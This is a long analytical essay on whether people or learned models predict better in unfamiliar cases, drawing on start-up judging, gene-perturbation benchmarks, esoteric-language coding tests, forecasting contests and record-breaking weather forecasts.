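The choice of what to predict may matter as well. Suppose a familiar start-up has a 40% chance of returning three times the investment and an unusual one has a 2% chance of returning 100 times the investment, so that their expected returns are 1.2 and 2 times the investment. A tool that predicts survival would rank the familiar start-up higher, even if its predictions were perfectly accurate. The investor's mistake would be to treat a high chance of survival as a high expected return.

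### Judges who disagree

The other study, *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius, 2024), analysed 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 start-ups from 1 to 7 on a detailed list of criteria. At least three judges scored each start-up separately. Gius measured disagreement as the standard deviation of their scores and checked how the companies were doing in 2023.

Start-ups that divided the judges did better than others with the same average score. Those with 20% more disagreement raised about a third more funding and were about two percentage points more likely to achieve a successful sale or flotation. Controversial start-ups were no more likely to close, so disagreement wasn't simply a sign of risk.

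Gius's results don't support Felin and Sako's description of disagreement as the best predictor of a start-up's success. The table, calculated from his estimates, shows how much each outcome changes when disagreement or the average score rises by one standard deviation.

| Outcome in 2023, from Gius's estimates | More disagreement | Higher average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank on the business database Crunchbase, in percentiles | +1.9 | +9.5 |
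| Chance of at least $1 million in yearly revenue, in percentage points | +5.3 | +9.3 |
| Forecast chance of sale or flotation, in percentage points | +4.4 | +13.6 |

The average score also predicted total funding better than disagreement did. Disagreement was slightly better only at predicting funding among start-ups that raised their first money after the competition. The average score may predict funding partly because high scores bring prizes and publicity, which help start-ups raise money.

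Gius's explanation for the result is that competitors quickly copy an idea everyone likes, so a valuable idea needs some doubters. To test this, he used an OpenAI model to turn each start-up's description into numbers and measured its distance from the most similar other description. Among the less distinctive half, disagreement predicted more funding but not revenue, rank or a successful exit, so disagreement about ordinary ideas was probably mostly noise.

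The study is an awkward example for the column because Felin and Sako say that AI can't capture disagreement well, but Gius measured it with a standard deviation. He then fitted a formula to past data and found that it used information the judges had overlooked. An investor could feed the same numbers into a learned model. The judges would still have to supply the scores, and the formula might not work in other places, since about half the sample came from a single competition in Arizona. Gius does not claim that disagreement causes success.

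### Contrarians who turned out to be right

Premise 4 is true, since people sometimes reject the evidence, run an experiment and turn out to be right. But the examples don't show how often this happens. Felin and Sako picked Airbnb after it had succeeded. Gius recounts that the investor Fred Wilson turned the company down, while Wilson's junior colleagues and Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator, were enthusiastic. People therefore reached opposite judgments about Airbnb, and nobody could be sure at the time which was right.

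Felin and Holweg use the Wright brothers as an example. By 1903 many attempts at powered flight had failed, and some of the pioneers had died. Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of the age, thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible. The *New York Times* estimated that powered flight would take between one million and ten million years to achieve, a few weeks before the brothers flew. Wilbur Wright had written in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

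Felin and Holweg admit that they selected this example opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. This is a serious problem for using premise 4 to choose between people and models. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas, ten of which would work, and a founder pursues each one anyway. Ignoring the experts is a mistake 99% of the time, but it looks like insight in a history that covers only the ten successes.

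It may still be worth trying all 1,000. If each attempt costs £1 million and a success is worth £200 million, a 1% chance of success is worth £2 million. But a founder can work this out from an accurate estimate of 1%, without believing anything against the evidence. Felin and Sako contrast models, which identify likely outcomes, with people, who pursue unlikely ones. This contrast does not distinguish predicting from weighing, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as separate parts of a decision. A decision-maker can accept a model's prediction that success is unlikely and still go ahead because the payoff is large.

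Felin and Holweg could answer that progress depends on people who overestimate their chances, because few people would risk their savings and their lives on a 1% chance of success. That may be true of human inventors, but it doesn't follow that a lender needs overconfident officers to try out a few unusual loans.

Felin and Holweg have a stronger argument about competition. If every investor uses the same model, they will all bid for the same start-ups and drive up the price until little profit is left. To profit, an investor then needs a correct belief that rivals don't share. This would be true even if the shared model were perfectly accurate, so the argument is a reason to want different sources of judgment but has no bearing on whether models fail in unfamiliar cases.

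### Explanations and patterns

Another version of the argument is that reliable prediction in new circumstances requires an explanation, and that models find only patterns. Felin and Holweg illustrate this with the scientist Joseph LeConte, who pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The Wright brothers instead looked at how birds fly, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

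The modern equation for lift shows why this worked better:

*L* = ½ · *ρ* · *v*² · *S* · *C*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. In level flight, lift equals weight. A machine that weighs four times as much can therefore fly with the same wings if it goes twice as fast. Nothing in the equation stops at 50 pounds. That limit came from the power of birds' muscles, and every flyer in LeConte's data had muscles. The equation shows what an engine would change, while the pattern in the weights gives no hint of it.

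The lender faces a similar problem when it wants to change its own behaviour. Suppose its files show that 10% of firms with small loans default, compared with 5% of firms with large ones. Small loans may cause defaults because firms run out of money before the new kitchen is finished. Or officers may have given small loans to firms that already looked shaky. The files could be the same in either case. If the lender gave bigger loans to the firms that now get small ones, their default rate would fall to 5% under the first explanation, but stay at 10% or get worse under the second.

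More files of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, however good the model is. The lender needs either an assumption about how officers chose the loan sizes or an experiment, such as increasing some loans at random. This is the strongest part of the case against relying on past data, but a loan officer with the same files and no other knowledge couldn't choose between the explanations either.

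In practice she does have other knowledge, and may remember why her colleagues kept some loans small. A model fitted only to the lender's files lacks that knowledge. A language model has been trained on many explanations, including the lift equation and accounts of why small firms fail, and can apply them to a new case. Felin and Holweg regard this as repeating the words that go with reasoning. For a lender, it matters more whether the predictions hold up when circumstances change. Human explanations have to pass the same test, and LeConte's explanation of why people would never fly turned out to be wrong.

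### The case for mechanical prediction

Felin and Sako respond to Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who argue in *Noise* (2021) that "mechanical prediction is superior to people". By mechanical prediction they mean prediction by any fixed rule, from a simple formula to a learned model. Felin and Sako describe the claim as extending to rare and even one-of-a-kind decisions.

The main reason is consistency. Two officers may give different answers about the same firm, and one officer may give different answers on different days. For a single case, the expected squared error of an officer picked at random is

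(average error)² + (variance of the officers' judgments).

A fixed rule gives the same output every time, so its variance is zero. Suppose a bakery's true chance of default is 20%. The officers' estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so their expected squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. A model that always gives 25% has an expected squared error of 25 + 0 = 25, so it does better than the officers even though its estimate is too high.

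This inconsistency can be large. Gius found that 62% of the variation in the start-up scores came from judges scoring the same start-up differently, and only 38% from differences between start-ups.

A consistent model can still make larger errors than the officers if it is consistently wrong. Suppose the kelp farm's true chance of default is 30%, the officers' estimates average 25% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the model's estimate is 10%. The officers' expected squared error is 25 + 225 = 250, and the model's is 400. Whether the model or the officers do better on unfamiliar cases depends on how far off each is on average, which can't be inferred from the model's consistency.

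Direct evidence about one-of-a-kind decisions is also hard to find. To compare a rule with experts, researchers need many similar cases with known outcomes, which don't exist for a decision with no precedent. Even for recurring decisions, rules don't always outperform experts. In Dane County, following the bail recommendations automatically would probably have led to worse decisions than the judge made.

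The two sides are closer than they seem. Felin and Holweg quote Kahneman as saying in 2018 that people should give way to algorithms "whenever possible". In the same passage, he found it hard to imagine that "with sufficient data" there would still be things only people could do. The critics object that the data are often insufficient.

### Which premises hold

Premise 1, that a model's output is a function of past data, is true if we add the input and the model's design as factors, but it doesn't distinguish models from people. Premise 4, that people can doubt the data and create new data, is also true, although the examples don't show how often people who doubt the data are right.

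The other three premises depend on evidence. Premise 2 can be tested by counting the consequential decisions that lack useful data, though the count will vary with how people describe the decisions. Premise 3 holds only in its weaker form, that past data give no guarantee. How often models fail on unfamiliar cases will depend on the kind of change.

Felin and Sako assert premise 5, that nobody can automate counter-to-data reasoning and experiments, without arguing for it. Felin and Holweg allow that future systems might manage it. Software already runs simple experiments without people, such as showing website visitors two versions of a page and keeping the one that sells more. Choosing which questions to investigate, as the Wright brothers did when they settled on lift, propulsion and steering, is harder to automate.

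The missing premise, that people do better than models on unfamiliar cases, also needs evidence. The lender could start by recording what its officers and its model each predict for firms unlike any in its files, then checking later which firms repay.

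## How reliability on unfamiliar cases is tested, and what the tests find

If the lender records what its officers and its model each predict for unusual firms, it may have to wait years to learn which predictions were right. Researchers usually want an answer sooner, so they build unfamiliar cases from data they already have, or write new ones. Either method can make a model look better or worse than it is.

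### Training on the past, testing on the future

The simplest test splits the records by date. A lender could fit a model to loans made before 2020 and test it on later ones. This resembles real use, since a model is always applied to people who apply after it was trained. The score also reflects whatever changed in those years, without anyone having to identify the changes.

If the economy was calm throughout, though, the test contains hardly any shift, and a good score is little evidence of how the model will perform in the next recession. Later information can also leak into the earlier data. For example, if the files show each firm's current credit rating, which agencies lower after a default, a model fitted to them will seem to predict defaults that the rating already reflects.

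Leaks are harder to prevent with language models. Researchers who test a model on past events have to trust that its training data ends before those events. If the model can search the web, it may also find a page written or edited afterwards. Some claims that language models match expert forecasters are based on tests of this kind. The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

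### Holding out whole groups

The lender could instead remove every restaurant from its files, fit a model to the remaining firms and test it on the restaurants. This shows whether what the model learned from other trades also applies to restaurants. The test may be easier than it looks. In the materials study, most of the left-out elements closely resembled others in the training data. A score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If a rule that predicts repayment for everybody is correct for 92% of restaurants, a model that is correct for 90% is no improvement on that rule.

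*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared neural networks with simple linear models at predicting how switching genes on or off in a cell changes the activity of other genes. Biologists cannot test every combination of genes in a laboratory, so several groups had built neural networks to predict the results. Some of these were foundation models, first trained on measurements from millions of cells.

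The first test used data from an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained seven models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. The main baseline was a sum on a logarithmic scale:

predicted (A and B) = measured (A) + measured (B) − measured (neither).

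If switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and switching on gene B triples it, this formula predicts that switching on both will multiply it by six. The formula uses no data on pairs, but all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did.

The formula can't predict interactions, where the effect of a pair of genes differs from the sum of their individual effects, though a learned model might. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, and no model was better at identifying them than a baseline that assumes the cell doesn't change.

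They then tested five of the seven models, leaving out two as unsuitable, on single genes that were not altered in the training data. None consistently beat a small linear model, or even the average result for the genes in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model first trained on gene changes in a different cell line. Training on unaltered cells helped only slightly, although there was far more data of that kind.

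Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they compared their models with weak alternatives. One paper used a linear model for comparison that seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues invited the models' developers to review the code for the tests, which makes a simple mistake in running the models less likely. However, three of the seven models weren't designed for this task, and all four data sets came from cancer cells.

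### The dispute over how to score gene predictions

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, also found that simple averages did about as well as leading models on ten data sets. They attribute this to many different gene changes disturbing cells in similar ways. In one data set, 46% of altered cells were in the same phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unaltered ones. Common scores measure how well a model predicts the difference between altered and unaltered cells, so a model can score well by learning only this shared response.

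Suppose altering any gene raises the activity of one group of genes by 10 units, and the choice of gene moves this figure up or down by 1. A model that always predicts 10 gets most of the change right, but it can't help a biologist decide which gene to alter. Viñas Torné and colleagues therefore score only the part of the change specific to each altered gene. By that standard, the effects of altering unseen genes are much harder to predict than the usual scores indicate, although some methods partly recovered the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

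*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets using 24 measures. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95 for most data sets. It was highest when altering the gene had little effect, because a prediction of almost no change is then nearly right. When the researchers scored the predicted changes in activity instead, the models did better on large effects than on small ones.

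In that comparison, a method called PerturbNet, which wasn't among the seven in the 2025 test, was best at identifying which genes would respond, both for unseen genes and for new pairs. No method generalised consistently to unseen cell types. The choice of measure can therefore change which model looks best, but even on a favourable measure, none of them can dependably replace the experiment. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, an April 2026 review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, also reports that foundation models for cell data often do no better than simpler approaches. It shares a first author with the 2025 test, so its support isn't fully independent.

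### Altering familiar tasks

A third test design changes a task so that a memorised answer is wrong but the same reasoning still works, as in the shuffled alphabets and the variations on the Alice puzzle. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on what it had memorised. But accuracy can also drop because the change makes the task harder in other ways. GPT-4, for example, seemed to miscount positions in a shuffled alphabet.

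*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) kept the problems the same and changed the programming language. It used five languages that are deliberately awkward and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as dialogue in a play. In principle, each language can express any program that Python can.

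The 80 problems range from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a model solves one only if its program passes six tests. The five models received each language's documentation, and the researchers tried helping them in other ways, such as showing worked examples or returning error messages. For each language, the table gives the best score any model reached with any kind of help and the number of public GitHub projects tagged with that language.

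| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got the highest score outside Python and JavaScript, solving nine problems in Befunge-98 when it could correct its program after seeing the errors. All nine were among the 20 easiest. No model solved any of the 60 harder problems in any of the five unusual languages. Giving models three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

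Between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the rules of the language and wouldn't run, so reading the manual was not enough for the model to learn the grammar of these languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs obeyed the rules but many did the wrong thing, so the model often failed to translate a method into the language even when it knew the grammar.

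Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to a lack of training examples. That is probably part of the reason, but the scores don't closely follow the number of public projects in each language. Whitespace has more than Befunge-98, yet no model solved any problem in it. The languages are also difficult by design, and a comparison with Python doesn't show how well a human programmer would do with the same manual. A programmer new to Brainfuck might sensibly start by writing a translator from an easier language. The test allowed at most five attempts per problem, which gives a model less room to experiment than interactive puzzle games do.

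GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The scores are good evidence that perfect results in Python did not carry over to these languages in spring 2026, but weaker evidence of what the newest models can do.

### Selecting pictures that other models find hard

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes its unfamiliar cases from ordinary photographs of everyday scenes and streets in which people had labelled the objects. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label fitted its picture. The researchers put a picture and label in a hard group if both models scored them as a poor match, and in an easier group if only one did. They then asked ten newer models whether each picture contained the object and, separately, whether it did not, so a model that always answers "yes" would be right half the time.

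OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on ordinary pairs, 73% on the easier group and 65% on the hard group. Google's Gemini scored 91%, 72% and 64%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard group to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary pairs to 78%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date as a measure of current models' performance. Some of the drop also comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the pictures. Pairs that are difficult for two models are likely to be difficult for a third, and they probably include a disproportionate number of wrong labels, although the researchers checked samples by hand. Many of the objects are common things that are hard to make out or out of place, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a van, rather than unfamiliar ones.

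The lender would have the same problem if it tested a new model on the applications that its two previous models had misjudged. It would learn that some applications are hard for all three models and that an old model may be a poor check on a new one, but not how the new model handles applications from kelp farms.

### Keeping the questions secret

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. Sharma and Chopra cite a study in which some models were up to 8% less accurate on new school-maths problems than on a popular set of the same kind. In another study they cite, changing the order of multiple-choice answers reduced accuracy on a well-known test by up to 13%, so the models weren't choosing answers by content alone.

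Researchers can avoid leaks by writing new questions and keeping them private until the test is over. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which mathematicians submit problems they have solved but not published, and the organisers pick ten. Each AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with no further help. About 30 experts then grade the solutions without knowing who wrote them, and score correctness separately from the quality of the explanation and the credit given to earlier work.

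*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems right in the project's second round, in June 2026. The model couldn't have memorised the solutions, so this is strong evidence that models can solve some problems whose answers they have never seen. The success rate is much less certain, because seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Newer models have also come out since.

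A secret problem may still be familiar, because a method that mathematicians have used for decades may solve it. Secrecy prevents a model from copying the answer but doesn't show how much the problem differs from those in the training data.

### Forecasting events that haven't happened

The answer to a question about the future can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet. Forecasting contests also help fill the gap in evidence about one-of-a-kind cases, because they average results over hundreds of different events. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

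ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from the firm Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often concern one-off events.

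ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Harford's Arabic newspaper column, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. Much of the best systems' advantage therefore seems to come from the harness, the software around the model. Cassi's harness breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

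The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

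The market price is also missing as a baseline. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the current price for each market question, and because that price is a forecast, they could copy it. Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Without that allowance, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. A system could therefore match superforecasters on market questions with little information beyond what the price already reflects.

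Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the old human baseline by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is the source of the figures in the table. A score of zero means a team of the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means the team did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
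|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better. As recently as February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027. Even so, people took the top four individual places in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Anyone who wants professional-quality forecasts still has to know which bots to use.

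AI systems took first, second and fifth place in another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI firms, likens recent tournament results of this kind to exhibition matches and considers them a less stringent test than a direct comparison. The Hindustan Times article also reports that the firm FutureSearch had gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June by betting where its AI disagreed with market prices. This hints that some systems can beat market prices, but one firm's gain over a few months could be luck.

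Together, the contests are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this type. But many of the questions are less novel than they appear. One from the spring season was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026, which a forecaster can largely answer from earlier quarters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far tend to have short time horizons and to be automatically generated.

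Decision-makers also often need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the kelp farm if the lender grants the loan and what will happen if it refuses. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Those systems are now old, and the institute is preparing a new test.

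### What a failed prediction proves

A low score shows that a particular method failed with particular data, but not that the outcome is unpredictable. Proving that would mean ruling out every other method, description of the cases and source of data, whereas one successful method is enough to prove that an outcome can be predicted.

Mathematical proofs that a method fails have the same limit, because they apply only to that method. A simple network with one layer provably can't tell whether an odd number of its inputs are switched on, but a network with two layers can. Giving up on all neural networks because of that proof would have been premature.

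Competitions are better evidence, because many people try different methods. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used detailed records of children's lives to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple model. Perhaps nobody can predict these outcomes well, but better data might still help, because the records had many gaps and some outcomes, such as a child's "grit", are hard to measure.

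In the gene tests, seven elaborate models did badly, but a linear model in the same study, trained on more relevant data, did better on unseen genes. The results were therefore more predictable than the elaborate models' scores suggested. Repeated failures can still guide someone who has to choose a tool today. A biologist, for example, has good reason not to replace an experiment with any of those seven models, even if a future model might do better.

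### Why the results differ

Across these tests, models tended to do well when their training data or input contained something close to the new case. Gene changes in one cell line helped predict changes in another, and the forecasting systems could read the latest news before answering. Models did worst when they needed something that neither source supplied in usable form, such as how two genes interact or how to write a working program in Whitespace. More data helped little when it was less relevant, as in the materials study.

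The forecasting results seem to conflict with the others. AI systems matched experts on political and economic events, where conditions keep changing, but did not beat simple arithmetic in predictions about cells, whose underlying chemistry stays the same. This is partly because the tests used very different models. The forecasting systems combine 2026 large language models with news searches, while the gene models learned from cell measurements and had no comparable source of new evidence.

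The tests also used different baselines. One was superforecasters, who score 68.9 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50, so a system can equal them and still be wrong often. In the pair test, the baseline was the sum of two measured effects, which is hard to beat because most effects do add up. A lender should care about both how a system compares with the best available alternative and how reliable it is.

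Most of these tests also don't compare models with people. The gene studies compare models with formulas, *EsoLang-Bench* compares models' results in unusual programming languages and in Python, and *OODBench* compares their results on hard and ordinary pictures. Only the forecasting contests directly test whether people do better than models on unfamiliar cases, and in those contests the best human forecasters no longer have a clear lead.

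A lender can test a model on its past loans without waiting for new ones to finish. It could fit the model to every firm except those whose income depends on a harvest, then compare the model's predictions for the excluded firms with those of a simple rule and with the estimates its officers wrote down at the time. Because the old files contain only firms that received loans, the lender would still learn little about how the model handles the kinds of applicant it has always turned away.

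## Record-breaking weather as a test of extrapolation

Weather allows a more exact test of machine learning in unfamiliar cases than lending does. Forecasters find out within days what happened, whatever they predicted. A record high is by definition higher than every earlier temperature in the local data, so nobody has to judge whether it counts as unusual. Learned models can also be compared with a strong alternative, the forecasts that meteorologists have produced from physical equations for decades.

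A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and calculates, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between them. The equations are the same at 41°C as at 31°C, although the model has to approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud. A learned model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Its developers usually fit it to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most learned models also start from a physics-based system's estimate of current conditions, so the two methods aren't fully independent.

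Learned weather models are far faster than physics-based ones and usually more accurate on average. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Ordinary days dominate such averages, so the result doesn't show how well learned models forecast record-breaking days.

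### Cyclones missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned weather model, FourCastNet, could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than those in its training data. The lower the air pressure at the centre of a cyclone, the stronger the storm. From one copy of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. From another copy, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

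Models trained with strong storms forecast strong cyclones fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from models trained without them, the pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. Even when started from a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. Removing data at random didn't cause the same failure, so the smaller amount of data wasn't the cause. The models without strong storms were also about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so a good general test score would not have revealed the failure.

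The models' training data did include low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often fall below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture, and training on the former didn't help the models predict strong tropical cyclones. Training on strong tropical cyclones from other regions did help. When the researchers removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the models correctly predicted that cyclones in the missing region would intensify, many of them to well below 970 hPa. These models were still less accurate than models trained on all the data.

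A follow-up by Sun and colleagues, which Messori and colleagues describe, found the same kind of borrowing in a real event. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and another learned model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar storms in other parts of the world and call it "translocation". The models extrapolated beyond Dubai's own history but probably didn't have to extrapolate beyond the training set as a whole. Similarly, a model fitted to the files of every lender in the country might do well on one lender's first loan to a kelp farm because other lenders had already financed a few.

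A local record is therefore a milder test than the cyclone experiment. The value is new for that place in that month, but the training data may still include similar weather from other places or months.

### Records that learned models underestimated

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran the first large test on record-breaking weather. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. All four give a single value for each place and time. The study counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although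 a single heatwave can produce many of the heat records.

Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but on record days HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The gap was largest in short-range forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018 and concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, called physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events.

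### A correct forecast that looks wrong

Even a correct forecast can have errors that grow with the size of the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its scoring method with a place where the record is 40°C and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. Suppose the forecast is exactly right, so that temperatures over many such days follow this curve. A forecaster who has to give one number should say 41°C.

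If somebody checks only the days that reached 43°C, the forecast of 41°C will be at least 2°C too low on every one. The check keeps days on which the unpredictable part of the weather pushed the temperature up and leaves out days on which it pushed the temperature down. Raising the cut-off makes the forecast look worse. It is too low by an average of 0.3°C on days above 40°C, 1.5°C on days above 42°C and 2.4°C on days above 43°C. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that whenever a forecast is the true average of the possible outcomes, selecting days by a high outcome makes it look too low, and raising the cut-off never shrinks the gap.

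This way of checking also rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who always says 43°C is exactly right on the days that reach 43°C, but that forecaster's average squared error over all days is 5, compared with 1 for the forecaster who says 41°C.

The learned models in Zhang and colleagues' test are especially vulnerable to this effect because developers train them to minimise the average error, which favours predicting the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible future, which may be hotter or cooler than the middle. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with the average of 50 physics-based forecasts from the same centre. On days with heat records, HRES predicted higher temperatures than that average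 more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error, so averaging makes even physics-based forecasts look worse on those days.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second test to check for this problem, selecting cases where the forecast, instead of the observed weather, broke the record. HRES still did better, so selection may not explain their whole result. Selection can't explain the cyclone result, because Sun and colleagues tested every version of FourCastNet on the same 20 storms, and only the versions trained without strong cyclones failed badly.

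### Scoring every day

The remedy is to ask for probabilities and score them on all days, including those without a record. In the example, the correct chance of breaking the 40°C record is 84%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 84% scores 0.025 on record days and 0.71 on other days, for an average of 0.133. A forecaster who always says 100% scores a perfect 0 on record days but 1 on other days, for an average of 0.159. Always saying 100% therefore beats the correct forecast only if the days without a record are left out. A score is called proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best result on average.

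The Brier score covers only whether the record falls. To judge how far the temperature goes beyond it, researchers add up Brier scores for every threshold *z* from the record *u* upwards:

score = ∫ from *u* to ∞ of [*F*(*z*) − 1(*x* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and 1(*x* ≤ *z*) equals 1 if the actual temperature *x* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The forecast centred on 41°C scores 0.23 if the temperature reaches 41°C and 1.45 if it reaches 43°C. If the temperature stays at or below 40°C, the forecast scores 0.60. This penalizes it for giving a high probability to a record that didn't happen, which removes the reward for exaggeration.

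Single forecasts are harder to score fairly. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the April study's lead author, scored the same forecasts for 2022 in several ways. HRES generally came first when only record days were counted, but it came last at longer lead times under a squared-error score that covers all days but concentrates on values beyond the record. The table shows why, using heat records.

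| Biegert and colleagues, heat records in 2022 | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

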